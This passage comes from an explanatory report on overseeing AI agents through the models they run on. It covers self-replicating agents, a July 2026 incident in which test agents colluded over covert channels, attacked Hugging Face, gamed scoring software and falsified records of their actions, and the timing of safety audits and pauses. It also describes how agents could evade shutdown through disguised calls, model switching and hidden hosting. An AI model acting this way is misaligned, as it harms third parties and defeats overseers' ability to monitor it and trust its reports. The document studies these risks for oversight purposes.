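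The pace of new models could change as well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to greater spending and other inputs.

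A forecaster who accepts the estimate shouldn't simply halve the doubling time of 3.6 months, since that figure comes from recent models and may already include part of the speed-up. A shortage of chips or a pause in training would slow progress by delaying the next model, but users could keep improving harnesses and raising budgets for the models they already have.

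## Overseeing populations of agents through the models they run on

A company that runs a model for others can change or cut off every agent that calls it, whoever built the harness. The model is therefore a possible point of control over agents that are too numerous to inspect one by one. How much control it gives depends on whether the agents can work without that company's model and whether the company notices what they are doing.

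### What a provider can do to an agent

OpenClaw is a useful example because its harness is free, and users run it on their own computers or on rented servers. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 as a personal assistant for calendars, email and reminders, and it became very popular in late January 2026. Within about a week, users had directed more than a million agents to open accounts on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. *Agents Unleashed*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes the text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. They include IDENTITY.md, which describes the agent, SOUL.md, which holds the rules for its behavior, and USER.md, which describes its owner. Both the agent and the user can edit these files.

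None of these files contains a model. OpenClaw sends its prompts to whichever model the user has chosen, by default Claude Opus or Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can influence the agent in several ways:

- **Access.** It can close the account that the agent uses, and the agent then fails at its next call.
- **Usage limits.** It can cap the number of tokens per minute or per month, which limits how much the agents on one account can do.
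- **Safety training.** It can train the model to refuse certain requests. The training applies in every harness, although the text in the prompt still affects how often the model refuses.
- **Version changes.** It can retire a model or put new weights behind the same name, which changes all the agents that use that name.

The provider also receives everything the harness puts in the prompt, including the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and history, so it can search this text for signs of misuse.

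Anthropic has no such control over the harness. It can't delete a SOUL.md file from a user's computer or repair a faulty tool there. The developer of an open-weight model loses most of its influence at release. Meta can't revoke access to copies of Llama that people have already downloaded, and further training can remove the model's safety training.

### Agents that copy themselves

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers what would happen if agents like these began to spread without anyone in charge of them. Earlier concern about AI systems copying themselves had focused on models stealing their own weights, which is hard partly because the files are so large. A model with 500 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte and would need about nine days to upload at 10 megabits per second. The files that define an OpenClaw agent total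 about 50 kilobytes and would upload in a fraction of a second, and the rest of the harness is free to download.

In the post's harmless example, Alice asks her agent to copy itself. The agent rents a server through her account, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files across and starts a second agent with the same personality. The worrying case is an unsupervised copy that goes on to make more copies. Such an agent would have to pay for its server and model calls, or find free ones. The author notes that many attempts by agents to earn money have failed, but some have succeeded.

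If agents began copying themselves on a large scale, natural selection would apply to them. Agents can edit the files that define them, so the copies would diverge, and those better at surviving and spreading would become more common. Such a population would probably grow more capable over time, but only within limits set by the underlying model.

The UK AI Security Institute had already tested for this possibility in April 2025 with RepliBench. The test dealt mainly with models copying their own weights, but it also covered agents that depend on a provider's model. The post's author learned of this only after publication and credits RepliBench with the idea.

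Noticing such agents, the first step in stopping them, could be difficult because each would look like an ordinary web application that calls a language model. The post identifies four main ways to shut them down once they are found.

| Who could act | What they could do | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies | Switch off the agent's server | Hidden or distributed hosting |
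| Model providers | Block the agent's calls | Disguised calls, or a change of model |
| Payment services | Cut off its money | Cryptocurrencies, which are easy to create and replace |
| Security experts | Exploit flaws in the agent's software | Rapid repairs to that software |

Model providers would at first be best placed to oversee agents, because there are many hosting companies but only a few developers of leading models. Even so, they would struggle to block the right agents. Suppose that 100 agents out of a million have no one in charge, and that a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 95 uncontrolled agents and about 10,000 legitimate ones. A provider that blocked them all would cut off roughly 100 paying customers for each uncontrolled agent it stopped.

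The post compares these agents to computer viruses, which cost money and are hard to eradicate, and doesn't treat them as a threat to civilization. In 2021, for example, authorities from eight countries seized the servers behind the malware Emotet, and within a year it was spreading again. The likely harms are scams, spam and wasted computing power. The post proposes testing whether agents can find and pay for hosting and keep themselves running for a week, and measuring how often they try.

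### When agents can change models

One objection to overseeing agents through their models is that an agent defined by text files isn't tied to any one model. If Anthropic blocks the agent, it can switch to a model from OpenAI or Google, or to an open-weight model that no developer can withdraw. OpenClaw already supports all of these.

The author accepts this but replies that, in March 2026, only the most sophisticated models could keep an agent running for long, so the agent had few other models to move to. The author expected more models, including open ones, to reach that level later.

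That answer is probably out of date, or soon will be. Most estimates put open-weight models three to nine months behind closed ones. Even with a nine-month lag, the best open-weight models of December 2026 would match the best closed models of March 2026. Open-weight models may be further behind on long tasks, which matter most for an agent that has to support itself.

An agent on an open-weight model still needs a computer that can run the model. Fifty kilobytes of text will fit on any computer, but the best open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most such agents would have to rent access from a hosting company. That company can block them just as a developer could. An agent could avoid this by using a model small enough for a laptop, but it would be much less capable.

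Closed providers can hinder an uncontrolled agent by forcing it onto a weaker model, but they probably can't stop it on their own. Stopping it would require many hosting companies to cooperate, and some of them may have little reason to help.

### One fault in many agents

Agents that share a model's weights also share its faults. Suppose a model does something seriously wrong on one task in 10,000. A single agent that completes ten tasks a day would do this about once every three years, but ten thousand such agents would together do it about ten times a day. If a particular situation triggers the fault, nearly every agent in that situation may go wrong at the same time.

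In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events from about 1,300 transcripts and a large collection of messages. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal one. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to deceive the scoring software.

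OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. They divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring software worked.

METR looked at 533 agents that had already been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group, and METR also found that they were generally inclined to help other agents.

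The weights may not be the only cause. The agents also had the same kind of task, which for many was impossible, and they were reading one another's messages. Because the 700 agents recruited one another, they are not 700 independent pieces of evidence about a model. OpenAI had also deliberately weakened one of the usual safeguards, and says all the models involved had reduced refusals for hacking requests.

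Both GPT-5.6 Sol and the internal model took part in the attack, so the fault wasn't confined to one set of weights. But OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the internal model, a research prototype that the company never meant to release, as the main driver. The models also come from the same developer, so they may share a weakness from similar training. The cleanest comparison would put each model in an identical situation, but METR had no way to run the internal model.

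The incident is also a warning that a provider can't use its power over agents until it notices that something is wrong. OpenAI owned the weights and ran the agents on its own systems, so it could have stopped them all, yet the agents worked together for days. METR notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May.

Overseers may find it harder to notice problems if agents interfere with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified some of the record of their actions, though only in small tests, and they were trying to deceive the scoring software, not people. METR searched for such cases with classifiers that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but the classifiers missed several that the investigators knew about, probably because the deception was so complex. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents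 may also share their blind spots.

OpenAI has since changed its approach. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, and in every internal deployment where they have tools. The company also considers it safest to train frontier models without live internet access. A shared model helps here, because what OpenAI learns from one agent's failure can improve the training or monitoring of all the others.

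### When a change should trigger a new audit

Companies also try to find dangerous abilities before anything goes wrong, using safety frameworks that set out when they will test a model and what they will do if it proves dangerous. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues examined the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They acknowledge that the companies already test models in strong harnesses, but they object to the timing. The triggers for a new assessment are mostly events in training, such as the end of a training run or a large increase in computing power, so rewriting a harness between assessments does not trigger a new one.

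In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) makes a similar criticism of laws. Governments had largely assumed that AI would advance through larger pretraining runs, but companies were increasingly improving their models by letting them reason for longer during use. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of pretraining would miss these gains.

The criticism applies only partly to Anthropic's current rules. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released to the public, so it reassesses old models even if their weights haven't changed.

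Between these reports, two events call for an extra analysis. One is the public release of a model significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public. The other is a finding that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks than the models already analysed. Neither clearly applies when one of those analysed models gets a better harness. The next scheduled report could cover the change, but it may be months away, whereas a typical Meta-Harness search takes a few hours.

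More frequent reports wouldn't necessarily be better, because rushed, poorly set up tests can miss more than careful ones run half as often. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter one encouraged rushed attempts to bring out a model's abilities, according to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026). The company also admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts.

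OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside release. A customer who builds a better harness doesn't trigger a new review, because the model stays at the same stage. Continuous monitoring partly makes up for this because it can detect dangerous behavior whatever the cause, but it can't reveal an ability that no agent has yet used.

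Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues want auditors to watch for agents that expand their own tools or change how they break down tasks. They also warn that an agent allowed to rewrite its own tests may learn to pass them without improving. Their theory assumes that a new harness can let a frozen model do tasks it otherwise couldn't, but there is a practical reason to audit harnesses even if that assumption is wrong. If a new harness raises the success rate on some dangerous task from 1% to 60%, the danger has grown, even though the model could already do the task occasionally.

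A bigger difficulty is the number of false alarms, because developers change harnesses constantly and most changes achieve little. Qwen Code went through 35 releases with no clear improvement, and a rule requiring an audit after each one would have wasted a great deal of effort. Providers also can't inspect every harness, because they see the instructions and tool descriptions in the prompt but not the code on their customers' computers.

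Basing the trigger on results may work better. An evaluator could run a fixed set of tasks every month in the best harnesses then available, and do a full assessment if the score rose by more than an agreed amount. Under this rule, Qwen Code's updates would not have triggered an assessment, but GPT-5.6 Sol's jump on BrowseComp-Plus would have. The rule would still miss a harness that its developer kept secret, and a gain on a dangerous task that the monthly tests didn't cover.

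### What a pause in training leaves running

In the forecasting formula, a pause in training sets m, the gain from new models, to zero, but the gains from better harnesses (h) and bigger budgets (b) can continue. A moratorium on new data centers would also restrict budgets somewhat by making computing power scarcer. It would do little to restrict harnesses, skill files and test suites, which are mostly text and short programs that almost anyone can write. Trying out a new harness takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a frontier model.

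Suppose that new models alone would double agents' time horizons every 3.6 months, and that better harnesses and bigger budgets add another 0.7 doublings a year. Horizons would then grow about 16-fold in a year. A year-long pause on new models would reduce that to about 1.6-fold, but agents would still become noticeably more capable. If harnesses and budgets added two doublings a year instead of 0.7, horizons would quadruple during the pause.

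The gains from better harnesses would probably shrink as a pause went on, since replacing a crude harness helps far more than updating a good one. Some ideas, such as large teams of agents that coordinate reliably, may not work without stronger models. Searching for better harnesses also takes many tokens, which would cost more if computing power were scarce.

A pause would also help evaluators. While a model's weights stay the same, evaluators can keep trying new harnesses, and each better one brings the measured score closer to the model's ceiling. When models change every few months, evaluators have to start again before they have learned what the last one could do.

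The pauses companies have announced are much more limited. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest planned run on hold. Many projects involving Astra or hacking also had to wait for tighter security.

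In November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that no security incident prompted the decision. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new model before using it for research into the next one's abilities. This rule restricts what a new model can contribute to AI research, but Anthropic's existing models can still contribute more through better harnesses.

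The six-week delay may have little effect on the wider field. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses its model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. The figure depends on the group's assumptions, but a postponement much shorter than the delay is plausible because other companies are still training models and Anthropic can use the time for other research.

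The two sides disagree about how long a slowdown would have to last. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. Amodei favors slowing down enough to develop AI safely, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland argues that doing so would require slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one.

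Delaying a pretraining run would leave a company's engineers free to improve the harnesses around its current models. A pause in all AI research and development could cover that work too, but it would be very hard to enforce against millions of users who write skills and tools for models they already have.
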